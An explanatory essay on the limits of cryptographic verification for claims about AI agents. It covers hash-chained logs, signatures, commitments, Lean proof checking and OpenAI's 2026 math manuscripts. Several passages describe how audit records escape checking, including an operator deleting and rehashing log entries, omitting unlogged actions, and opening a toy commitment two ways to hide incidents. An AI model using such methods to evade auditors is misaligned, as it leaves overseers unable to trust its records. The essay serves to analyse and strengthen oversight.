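# Limits of verification: what cryptographic commitments can establish without an outside authority

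## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Cryptographic verification methods check facts about data or a computation without requiring trust in whoever supplied it. Web browsers, banks and software distributors have used such methods for decades. Several companies now offer them for AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending emails or moving money) to show what an agent did. Some proponents add that a system built this way can establish its own reliability, so its users don't need to trust anyone. Critics reply that this always requires someone outside the system.

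Suppose a developer publishes a digitally signed and timestamped record containing the sentence "Our AI agent had no safety incidents last month". A prospective customer asks who audited it. The developer answers that nobody did, and that no audit is needed because the record verifies itself: anyone can download the file, run a checking program and see it pass. The customer has to decide whether to let the agent into its own systems.

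The case is fictional, but only just. NexArt (2026), a vendor of sealed records of AI runs, advertises that a company can produce them on its own machines with no outside service, and its press release includes the line "Certification is optional." (For customers who want more, it sells a signed statement from a separate NexArt server.)

### The tools, in plain words

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of content. Changing one character of the developer's record changes the fingerprint, so anyone who noted it on Monday can tell on Friday whether the file is still the same. Programmers can also chain hashes together by including in each line of a log the hash of the line before it, so a later edit to one line invalidates every hash after it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a small tool that keeps an agent's log this way, along with its limit. An operator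 who holds the whole chain can delete a day's entries and recompute the hashes that follow, and the file will still be consistent with itself. Help Net Security's *Asqav* (2026) quotes the creator of a similar tool, who says the chain breaks if someone "tries to omit" an entry. That is true when someone removes an entry and an outsider already holds a later hash from the chain, but not when the event was never recorded.

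A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature on the developer's record ties the sentence to the developer's key. The timestamp is usually another signature, which a time service computes over the record's hash and the current time.

A commitment fixes a value now so that its owner can reveal it later. It is usually compared to a locked box. The receiver holds the box but cannot see inside (hiding), and the sender cannot change the contents (binding). To answer the suspicion that it picked its definition of "safety incident" to suit the results, the developer could have committed to the definition before the month began and revealed it when the month ended.

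With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can convince a checker that a statement is true while keeping the data behind it secret. For an AI model, the statement is typically "this model, given this input, produced this output", and the company can prove it without publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The checker still has to run the checking procedure.

An attestation is a signed statement, usually by hardware, about what software or data a machine is running. TRACE, a specification the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026, relies on attestations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* explains that a TRACE record links the machine's environment and software to the policies applied and the tools the agent used.

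*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of agent records on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. The developer's record would earn the top grade, while only two of the approaches the paper surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. But the scale measures only resistance to alteration, so a record can earn the top grade even if its contents are false.

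Burglar alarms are a useful comparison. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, mentions home alarms that send the security company an encrypted "all's well" signal every few minutes. The encryption is meant to stop a burglar from faking the signal, but it does nothing about a dead sensor on the back window. The householder also wants the signal to be accurate, whereas a developer gains from a clean report whether or not it is true. Anderson writes that a dependable system needs policy, mechanism, assurance and incentive to come together, and the checking program covers only part of the mechanism.

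### What each side holds

A cryptographer gives the more careful version of the proponents' view. *Technology Innovation Institute* (Aaraj, 2026), a Fortune commentary by that institute's chief executive, argues that where engineers need a high degree of assurance, "trust lives in the architecture" and rests on tests and evidence. Aaraj's example is a finance agent with authority to update supplier records and route payments. A written policy may limit what the agent can access, but it is not evidence that the limits held. She wants a record of which model ran, where it ran, what data it accessed and which approvals came first. She also wants an auditor, a regulator or a business partner to be able to confirm that record, so the developer in the example could not cite her to claim that it needs no auditor.

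Other writers go further. TechRadar's *Why AI needs zkML*, an opinion piece by the chief technology officer of Polyhedra, promises "decentralized, trustless verification" of AI models through zero-knowledge proofs, "without requiring external trust assumptions". Chainscore Labs' *why zkml will redefine trustlessness for ai agents* calls an agent's proven decision "self-verifying". Some of this literature shifts from claims about how outputs were computed to claims about their worth. The TechRadar piece begins with outputs "produced as expected" and ends with proving that outputs are "trustworthy". Chainlink's *Verifiable AI vs Trusted AI* says that cryptographic proofs ensure outputs are "accurate", but a model can be wrong even when a proof correctly shows that it ran as specified.

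*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the opposing view most plainly. It surveys the large number of AI-written reports of software vulnerabilities, many of which describe flaws that do not exist. One defence is to make researchers sign what they submit, but the paper notes that "The signature proves who submitted it, not whether it is true."

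People who design signed records tend to agree. The 2024 draft of W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, a standard for digital certificates such as diplomas and licences that became a full Recommendation in May 2025, warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) proposes a format for signed receipts of what agents do. It explains that a valid receipt shows that a given key issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent was right, whether its inputs were true, or whether anything in the world changed as the receipt describes. The disagreement is therefore more between the technical documents and some of the marketing than between cryptographers and sceptics.

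### Three theses inside one argument

The full opposing argument is that no architecture can make a false statement true, or an unchecked claim reliable, without a verifier outside the claimant. This argument combines several theses, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

1. The truth thesis: no mechanism changes whether a statement is true.
2. The reliability thesis: no mechanism makes an unchecked statement reliable.
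3. The authority thesis: the check must come from an external authority.

The truth thesis seems almost trivially true when the statement is a report. If the agent leaked a file on the 12th, the developer's sentence was false before anyone signed it and stayed false afterwards. Statements about controls are less simple, because a mail gateway that refuses every email without an approval on file makes it true that no unapproved email passed through it. Aaraj asks partly for this kind of enforcement, so we need some care in saying which statements the thesis covers.

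The reliability thesis can be proved, at least for claims of the developer's type. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers a firm which claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. There are two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval, and logged both. In the other, it also sent *c* without approval, but logged only *a* and *b*. The logs are identical and every signature verifies in both histories, so any rule that reads only the logs must return the same verdict in both. Since the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the only safe verdict is "undecidable". The same argument applies to the developer's record, with "incident" in place of "unapproved email".

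One authenticated incident is enough to contradict "no incidents", while supporting that claim requires evidence that would have revealed any incident. The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate. The email case is a constructed teaching example, and Zhao did not test the method. The core of the argument, though, depends only on the premise that the developer could have left something out.

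That premise is realistic. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record. Readers of such records could identify what went wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. A reader could check the record against a second log kept by the sandbox around the agent.

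Two words in the reliability thesis still need care. "Unchecked" is ambiguous because running a proof checker is a check, though perhaps of a different statement. "Reliable" is a matter of degree, because a customer may reasonably give some weight to the word of a developer with a long honest history and a lot to lose.

Nothing in Zhao's argument supports the authority thesis. Complete, independent records of deliveries and approvals rescue the email claim there, and the customer could read them without asking anyone for an opinion.

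### Outside verifiers and authorities

The dispute has four roles, and one person can fill more than one of them. The claimant, whom cryptographers call the prover, makes the claim and wants others to believe it. The relying party, here the customer, will act on the claim. An outside verifier is anyone or anything outside the claimant's control that checks the claim. An authority, or trusted third party, is an outside verifier whose word the relying party accepts without repeating the check.

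A customer who checks the signature on her own laptop is an outside verifier and has consulted no authority. If she accepts an audit firm's letter instead, the firm is her authority. Toraman's proposal similarly distinguishes the verifier, which performs the check, from the relying party, which reads the result.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating outside verifiers and authorities as the same thing. In *verifiable ai inference*, the blogger vrypan (2026) sets the goal "to remove the trusted authority entirely" and describes a replacement in which anyone could verify the proof independently. This would remove the authority but increase the number of outside verifiers. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, a page by the vendor o1Labs, recommends cryptographic receipts when someone who does not trust the operator needs convincing, and says ordinary logs are enough when the operator only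 has to convince itself. The developer starts from the claim that no authority is needed and concludes that nobody outside needs to check, but these sources support only the first claim. Critics make the opposite mistake when they conclude that an accredited body must check because someone outside must.

Whether an authority counts as outside depends on whom the relying party doubts. In Zhao's model, the mail gateway is independent because a different team runs it. That may satisfy a manager who doubts the agent team, but it should not satisfy a customer who doubts the firm, because the firm controls the gateway too. Halo-record's author wants a witness beyond the operator's control for the same reason, and told Help Net Security that asking prospects to trust a vendor's own logs "breaks the oldest rule in assurance".

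In everyday speech, calling someone "trusted" is praise, but in security engineering a trusted party is one whose failure or dishonesty can defeat the protection. A company trusts its payroll clerk in this second sense even if it dislikes him, because he can misdirect the wages. A party is trustworthy when there is good evidence that it will not do the damage it could do. "Trustless" should then mean that a design has removed some party able to cause harm, which is a real gain but leaves open whether any design removes all of them.

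### Three ways to be unverifiable

People also call a claim "unverifiable" for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Some claims, such as "Our agent is safe", can't be checked as worded because they don't specify a policy, a period or the evidence to judge them against. On Zhao's definition, such a claim fails as a checkable claim before anyone opens a record. A well-formed claim can also become uncheckable if someone loses the only log that would have settled it. Cryptography doesn't solve either problem, because the vague claim has to be rewritten and the lost log may be unrecoverable.

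Other claims can be checked, but nobody has done so. "No safety incidents" would be one such claim if the developer published complete logs from a gateway that another company runs, and no customer ever read them. Publication may deter a careless claimant, but the claim isn't verified until someone does the work of checking it.

There are also claims that only the claimant can check. Sahara AI's *agent guardrails* gives the standard example, the safety filters that a developer says it runs on its own servers. The developer might have misconfigured them or switched them off to save money, and users would not know. Sahara AI sells a remedy for this problem, but its description of the problem is fair. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are most useful for claims of this kind because they can let an outsider check a fact about a system while keeping the system private. The developer's incident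 record also belongs in this category, provided the developer has defined "incident" and kept the logs.

### The order in which to ask

Someone who receives such a record does better to start with the sentence and run the checking program afterwards. The program will pass, and if they run it first, as is natural, that result will influence how they judge everything after it.

1. What exactly is the claim? Zhao asks for the policy and its version, and for the actions and dates that the claim covers. For the developer that means a definition of "safety incident", and a statement of which agent it covers and over which days.
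2. What could settle it? The answer should name the records and who writes each of them, with a rule for turning them into a verdict, and both sides should fix that rule before anyone reads them. Some claims will turn out to need a measurement or a judgement that no record contains.
3. What does the attached cryptography establish? It helps to write this out as a sentence of its own ("the holder of this key signed these words by this date") and lay it next to the claim. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) would have records state explicitly what they do not establish, which saves the reader some of this work.
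4. What must the relying party still accept without a check? Candidates include the link between the key and the company, the time service, and the maker of any chip that signs attestations.
5. How much of the checking did the claimant do itself, or leave to its own AI system?
6. Who outside the claimant has checked, or could, and what would they be able to see?

The developer's record fails the first question because it does not define a safety incident, so the customer can send it back before opening the checking program.

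## Sorting the claim by what could settle it

Suppose the developer takes the returned record well and sends the customer a fuller reply, signed with the same key as before:

- "The log we published on 1 October has 41,212 entries, and none carries the label 'incident'."
- "We ran this classifier program on the log, and it flagged nothing."
- "From now on we will post a fingerprint of the log every night before midnight."
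- "No customer data left our servers in September."
- "The agent will never act against a customer's interests."

The checking program will pass all five sentences because it checks only the signature. The customer can sort them by asking how she would find out if each one were false. She would count the entries in the log, run the classifier again, and wait until midnight for the fingerprint. The customer data might have left by a route that the developer never logged, so she would need somebody who was watching that route. It isn't clear where she would look to disprove the last sentence, or when she could stop looking.

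Each sentence is an example of a different kind of claim: recorded data, computations and proofs, promises about the system's own future acts, facts outside the system, and claims about all future behaviour or about values.

### Recorded data

The sentence about log entries concerns only a file. Anyone with a copy can search it for the label and use a hash noted on 1 October to check whether the copy matches the original, so the customer doesn't have to take anyone's word for either.

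However, readers can easily mistake "the log contains no incidents", which is about the file, for the stronger claim "there were no incidents", which is about the world. As Zhao's email example showed, a log can't settle the stronger claim on its own.

### Computations and proofs

If the customer has the log and the classifier, and the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, she can settle the second sentence by running the classifier on the log. If the developer wants to keep the log private, a zero-knowledge proof can replace the rerun.

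Mathematics is the clearest example in this class, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. It also had an unusually large test in 2026, when AI systems began producing proofs faster than people could read them.

Many of those proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can check them. Take the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A proof could go like this:

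1. The expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).
2. A square is never negative.
3. Since *x* is at least −1, *x* + 1 is not negative either.
4. The product of two numbers that are not negative is not negative.

In Lean, each of these steps is broken down into smaller ones until every step is an instance of a basic logical rule, a definition or a result with its own checked proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. This check is mechanical and doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, so the search for a proof can be huge and untrustworthy. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote about 13 million lines of code.

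Nobody has to read those lines to rely on the result. A reader has to understand the formal statement and the definitions in it. She also has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Then she runs the kernel on her own machine. If she distrusts the kernel, she can run one of the independent checkers that other people have written in other programming languages. This is a reasonable precaution, since Tristan Stérin, using an AI model to hunt for bugs, found seven ways to make a different proof assistant, Rocq, accept a proof of a false theorem. (He found none in Lean's official kernel.)

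Such a reader has consulted no authority, so the authority thesis is false for theorems of this kind. This can make a large difference, as it does for the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott claimed a proof in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. Anyone who wanted to use the result had to read it all or trust a specialist. According to Quanta Magazine, a formal verification was complete as of 10 November 2026, and almost anyone can understand the conjecture's statement.

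### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them during an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and that OpenAI warned of possible issues in results without a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

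Accounts differ on how much of the collection a machine has checked. Quanta Magazine put it at about a third of the results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, gives about 42% of the main results and cites the repository. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. These figures may not count the same things, and OpenAI said it would keep adding formalizations. By any of these figures, a reader can't assume that a given manuscript has a checked proof.

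The warning proved justified within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen more. OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The repairs to the fourteen revised manuscripts ranged from proofs and hypotheses to an outdated citation. OpenAI says that an internal audit found the problems, which is to its credit, but readers could not have known on 6 October which manuscripts the audit would catch.

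Confirmation has come more slowly. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts close to his field of number theory. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, with some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. One of the best-known results is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that the proof had still not passed verification. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the result simplifies, said he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

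Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. However many there are, these failures don't weaken a theorem that the kernel has checked. But they matter for an unchecked manuscript, because a reader who can't follow the argument has to judge it by how often its source is right, and she can't work that out from the successes alone.

A proof also has to be public before anyone can check it. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had solved part of another famous open problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles and forces. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee has said that it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before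 it releases anything. For now, everyone else can only take the claim on authority.

### What a proof checker leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people take it to mean. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, for instance, subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *n* − 1 is never negative when *n* is a natural number, although in ordinary arithmetic the claim fails at *n* = 0. Lean's rule for subtraction is a deliberate convention, not a bug, and a reader who knows it won't be misled. The difference between the formal statement and the ordinary claim is called the specification gap.

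Closing that gap takes someone who understands both sides. Quanta Magazine contrasts Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts judged successful, with a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks and was "riddled with errors". A patient amateur could probably do the comparison for ternary Goldbach, but few people could do it for a theorem about fluid flow, and everyone else will rely on them. Readers may therefore still need an authority, but for much less than before, since the expert vouches for a page or two of definitions and the kernel checks the rest.

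Whether the written paper is right is a separate question. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean proof can be valid while the argument it supposedly translates is wrong. They gave a chatbot a "proof" that wrongly factored the cubic expression from above as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the argument in Lean. (At *x* = 0 that product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1.) The chatbot found the right factors without being asked to and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true, so Lean was right to accept the proof, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the written argument would have been mistaken.

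This can easily happen with AI translation. The model reads the written proof, drafts a Lean version and revises it until the checker accepts it. Nothing in that loop rewards staying close to the original, and if the original contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes work in which people used a model to prepare manuscripts and the model then formalized each argument.

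Bastounis and colleagues then turned to OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest results in the Lean code need *m* + 5, so they are weaker than the lemma. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different estimates by different arguments. The critics say that the Lean code is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't say the proof is wrong.

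Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI has responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is well supported, but the paper still needs ordinary refereeing. That should matter to anyone who wants to use the lemma, though not much to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down.

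### Promises that a mechanism can keep

The developer's promise to post a fingerprint every night is an exception to the rule that no architecture can make a false statement true. When the developer makes the promise, a mechanism can still affect whether it is kept. Some mechanisms, like the mail gateway, make a promise impossible to break, while others penalize breaking it.

Suppose the developer deposits 150 with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many separate computers maintain so that neither party can quietly change it. If no fingerprint arrives by midnight, the program pays the deposit to the customer. The program can't force the developer to post anything, but it can detect whether something has arrived. Suppose skipping a night would be worth 100 to the developer, perhaps because it wants time to rewrite an embarrassing entry. With the deposit at stake, skipping would leave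 the developer 50 worse off, so a developer that cares about money will keep its promise to post the fingerprint. Nobody outside has to report or judge anything, although the customer should read the program before she relies on it.

Suppose the developer instead promises to log every incident, with the same deposit and the same gain from breaking the promise. The program cannot detect an incident that nobody logged, so it depends on reports from outsiders, such as a customer whose data turned up somewhere else. If outsiders report half of the unlogged incidents, the expected loss from hiding one is half of 150, or 75. Hiding an incident then gains the developer 100 − 75 = 25 on average, so a developer that weighs only the money will hide it.

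In general, if breaking the promise gains *G*, the deposit is *D* and the chance of detection is *p*, the deposit works only when

*pD* > *G*.

If outsiders reported half the breaches, the deposit would have to be larger than 200. A deposit of 150 would be enough only if they reported more than two thirds.

The calculation leaves out reputation, repeated breaches and false reports. A developer with a reputation to protect loses more than its deposit when someone catches it, so the promise is safer than the formula implies. But the deposit can be lost only once, so a developer that plans to skip ten nights stands to gain 1,000 against the same 150, unless the program stops the service or demands a new deposit after the first breach. If the scheme relies on reports from outsiders, a customer who receives the deposit has a motive to invent an incident. Someone then has to decide whether her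 report is true, which brings back the authority the scheme was meant to avoid.

The customer can inspect the mechanism by reading the code and trying it out with a small sum. If the deposit is still there at the end of the month, she knows that a fingerprint arrived every night. But she wanted an honest log, which also depends on the context. The fingerprints have to come from the real log, the agent must have no unlogged way of acting, and 150 has to be enough money for the developer to care about. These conditions are harder to inspect than the code, and they can fail even when the program works perfectly.

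The context also includes the people who run the ledger. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about $50 million. Most of the Ethereum community then agreed to alter the ledger so that investors could get their money back. This showed that enough people acting together could overrule a program that nobody was supposed to control.

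The truth thesis therefore needs a restriction. A mechanism can't change whether a statement is true if the statement is about something already settled or something the mechanism can't affect. But it can make a promise come true if it can prevent a breach, or if it can detect breaches often enough and penalize them heavily enough to deter them.

### Facts outside the system

The claim "No customer data left our servers in September" falls under that restriction because September is over. A deposit placed now can't make the claim true. It might make the developer more reluctant to lie, which gives the customer some evidence, but only if there is a decent chance that somebody would discover the lie.

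A program can't look the answer up either. A complete record could settle the claim if it came from someone who would have seen the data leave, such as the company that carries the developer's network traffic. The customer can read that record and draw her own conclusion, but she has to take the carrier's word that it is complete, because she can't go back and watch the traffic. If she had monitored the connection during September, she could have relied on her own observations.

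### All future behaviour

The developer's last sentence has two difficult words, "never" and "interests". They are easier to deal with separately, so we start with a version that has only "never": "The agent will never reveal the customer's password, whatever anyone sends it."

Some critics answer that mathematics rules out any proof of such a claim, usually with Rice's theorem in mind. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not of how the program is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint that applies the theorem to AI safety, points out that it doesn't cover properties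 of a program's description. For example, a procedure can easily check whether a machine has at most 100 internal states.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that reveal the password. For any program *M*, we could write a new program that runs *M* and then prints the password if *M* stops. The new program reveals the password exactly when *M* stops, so the detector could be used to determine whether any program stops. This contradicts Turing's result, so a perfect detector can't exist.

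The theorem is about a single procedure for all programs, but the customer is interested in one program. A program that answers every message with "Thank you" will never reveal a password, and we can see this without a general procedure. People have proved far harder cases, including machine-checked proofs that the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler meet their specifications. Verified software can still fail where a proof's assumptions don't hold.

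Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Compilers for many programming languages already work this way, and reject some harmless programs because they can't prove them harmless. A customer could likewise refuse any agent that comes without a proof of safety. She would turn away some safe agents, but that may be worth it if the agent is going to handle her money.

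For a language model on its own, the main obstacle is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A model with a fixed limit on the text it reads and writes always stops, so in principle someone could try every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, and no test will cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Rice's theorem also becomes an obstacle once an agent can write programs and run them with no fixed limit on memory or time.

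Gumbau Mezquita argues that self-modification makes the problem worse. He shows that when systems rewrite their own code, no procedure can determine in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. He is replying in part to Melo and colleagues (2025), who proposed restricting advanced AI to designs that always halt. In his view, the restriction makes it possible to check each fixed system, but not to determine what that system will become. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

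This is a good argument against a certificate that claims to cover every future version of an agent. It is a weaker argument against certification in general, because he accepts that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment. A developer could freeze each version and release the next only when it has a proof of its own. Gumbau Mezquita would count that as giving up some of the system's generality, and he may be right, but many customers would be happy with the trade. (If the system has to prove things about its own successors, theorems by Gödel and Löb add a further difficulty.)

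### Values

Nobody has defined a customer's "interests" precisely enough to prove that an agent never acts against them. The same is true of "honest" and "aligned". The developer can replace part of the claim with a narrower promise that a payment gateway can enforce, such as that the agent will make no payment without the customer's approval. The rest is a matter of judgement, informed by tests and by how the agent has behaved so far.

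If an accredited body assesses this remainder, its certificate can raise the customer's confidence in the agent but cannot settle the claim. The body may well test more carefully than she could, and it has less reason to flatter the agent. But it can run only a finite number of tests, and it has to choose a definition of her interests, just as she would.

| Class of claim | What settles it | Is an outside authority needed? |
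|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The data itself, plus a hash noted earlier if the question is whether anyone has changed it | No, if the relying party can get the data |
| A computation or a mathematical proof | Running the computation again, or checking a proof of it | Not for the check; many readers will need an expert to say what the formal statement means |
| A promise about the system's own future acts | A mechanism that blocks every breach, or detects enough of them and makes them unprofitable | No, if the mechanism itself detects every breach; otherwise outsiders must report breaches, and someone may have to judge their reports |
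| A past or present fact outside the system | Observation, or complete records from someone who would have seen the event | Usually, unless the relying party observed it herself |
| All future behaviour, or values | For defined behaviour, a proof about the particular program, if anyone can find one; for values, nothing until someone restates the claim | Not if there is a proof that the relying party can check; without one, an authority can test and advise but not settle the claim |

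## What a commitment, signature or timestamp adds to a claim

Suppose the developer counts its October incidents and finds three. It doesn't want to publish the number before its annual report in January, and the customer worries that the developer will change it to zero by then. To address this worry, the developer can publish a commitment to the number now. In January, it opens the commitment by revealing the number, which the customer checks against the published value.

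A hash of the number alone would be binding but not hiding, because the customer could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one of the results matched. The developer therefore mixes in a random number, which it keeps secret until January. One way is to hash the two numbers together. A Pedersen commitment instead combines them using arithmetic that a reader can follow by hand.

### A commitment in small numbers

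The formula is

*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ mod *p*,

where *m* is the number of incidents, *r* is the random number, and *p*, *g* and *h* are public. "Mod *p*" means dividing by *p* and keeping the remainder. Take *p* = 23, *g* = 4 and *h* = 9. The powers of 4 then go through eleven values (4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6, 1) before they repeat, so this toy version can record counts from 0 to 10.

To commit to three incidents, the developer picks *r* = 5 and calculates:

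1. 4³ = 64, which leaves 18.
2. 9⁵ = 59,049, which leaves 8.
3. 18 × 8 = 144, which leaves 6.

It publishes *C* = 6. In January it reveals the 3 and the 5, and the customer repeats the calculation.

Until then she sees only the 6, from which she can learn nothing about the count. For every count from 0 to 10, exactly one value of *r* produces a 6: 0 goes with 4, 1 with 8, 2 with 1, 3 with 5, and so on. If the developer chose *r* at random, a 6 was equally likely whatever the count, so the commitment is perfectly hiding, meaning that no amount of computing power will help her work out the count.

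The same list also lets the developer cheat. In January it can reveal 0 and 4 instead. Since 4⁰ = 1 and 9⁴ = 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 6, the customer's check passes and the three incidents stay hidden.

The developer can find the second opening because it knows that *h* is a power of *g* (4⁸ leaves a remainder of 9). The commitment is therefore 4 to the power *m* + 8*r*, and two openings give the same *C* whenever their exponents leave the same remainder on division by 11. Here the exponents are 3 + 8 × 5 = 43 and 0 + 8 × 4 = 32, which both leave 10. Conversely, anyone who has two different openings can calculate the 8 from them, so nobody can change the count without being able to find that exponent.

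With numbers this small, anyone can find the exponent that turns *g* into *h* in a minute. Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows a practical way to find it with today's computers. But a person who produced *h* by raising *g* to a secret power already knows the exponent, so binding depends on who chose the parameters.

If nobody knows it, then when the developer reveals a 3 in January, the customer can be sure that the developer had settled on 3 in October. But if the developer had recorded three incidents, committed to 0 in October and revealed 0 in January, the check would also have passed, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on how many incidents there were.

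### Chains, trees and dates

A hash chain can commit the developer to a whole log, but to check one early line against the last hash, the customer has to work through all the lines after it. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes this much quicker. For a log with four entries, the developer builds one as follows:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
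3. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single value, the root, and publishes it.

To show that the third entry is in the log, the developer gives the customer that entry and the hashes D and AB. The customer hashes the entry to get C, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof, so for the developer's 41,212 entries she needs at most 16. The developer can show her the entry about her own data and keep the rest private.

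Such a proof shows that an entry is in the log. It doesn't show that every event has an entry.

A timestamp on the root shows that the log existed in its present form by a certain date, but not when each entry was written. The developer could write all of September's entries on the 30th, with invented times, and get a valid timestamp that evening. The nightly fingerprints the developer promised would make this harder, because an entry dated the 12th should already be in the log covered by that night's fingerprint. The developer could still write a false entry on the 12th itself.

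A signature identifies the keyholder who signed a claim but does not show that the claim is correct. Ding and colleagues see the same limit in watermarks, which address only where a text came from.

### A memory that nobody can edit

*On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents* (Wright, 2025) proposes storing everything an AI agent learns with its source, the time and a signature from whoever supplied it. The system hashes each item into a Merkle tree and writes the root to a public blockchain. New items can add to old ones but never replace them. The agent may state only what follows from the stored items by fixed rules of logic. Wright claims that such agents "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate, and cannot revise history", and concludes that they cannot lie. The main text sets out the design and reports no experiments.

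The claim about revising history is sound as long as the blockchain remains intact. If an operator later denies that its agent ever held some belief, anyone with the item and its Merkle proof can show that it did. The rule about reasoning is also useful because a language model can invent a source. In Wright's system, a statement with no stored item to support it would fail the check, and the system could discard it.

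The design offers much less protection against false items. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails a finance agent to say that the supplier's account number now ends in 4417, and the agent stores this on 1 October. A week later, the agent looks up the account to pay an invoice. It confirms that the item is in the tree and unaltered, correctly infers from it where to send the money, and pays the fraudster. Requiring the supplier's own signature would stop this fraud, but a supplier could still mistype its account number and sign the result.

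Wright accepts that errors will get in. A correction is a new item that refers to the old one, so the mistake stays visible and investigators can see exactly which belief led to the payment. But corrections are awkward for the agent, because one of Wright's safeguards rejects any new item that contradicts an item it builds on. He gets around this by adding qualifiers such as dates, so that one account number can hold "as of 1 October" and another "as of 8 October". That works if the supplier has changed banks, but not if the account never belonged to the supplier, because then the dated version of the old item is false too.

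The design also allows qualifiers about knowledge, so the agent could store a more cautious claim, such as "an email received on 1 October gave the account number as 4417". That claim will remain true, but it justifies a payment only if one also assumes that the email was right, which hashing can't show. Wright writes that truth in such a system is "a provable, cryptographically grounded claim", but the fraudster's account number would also be true by that definition.

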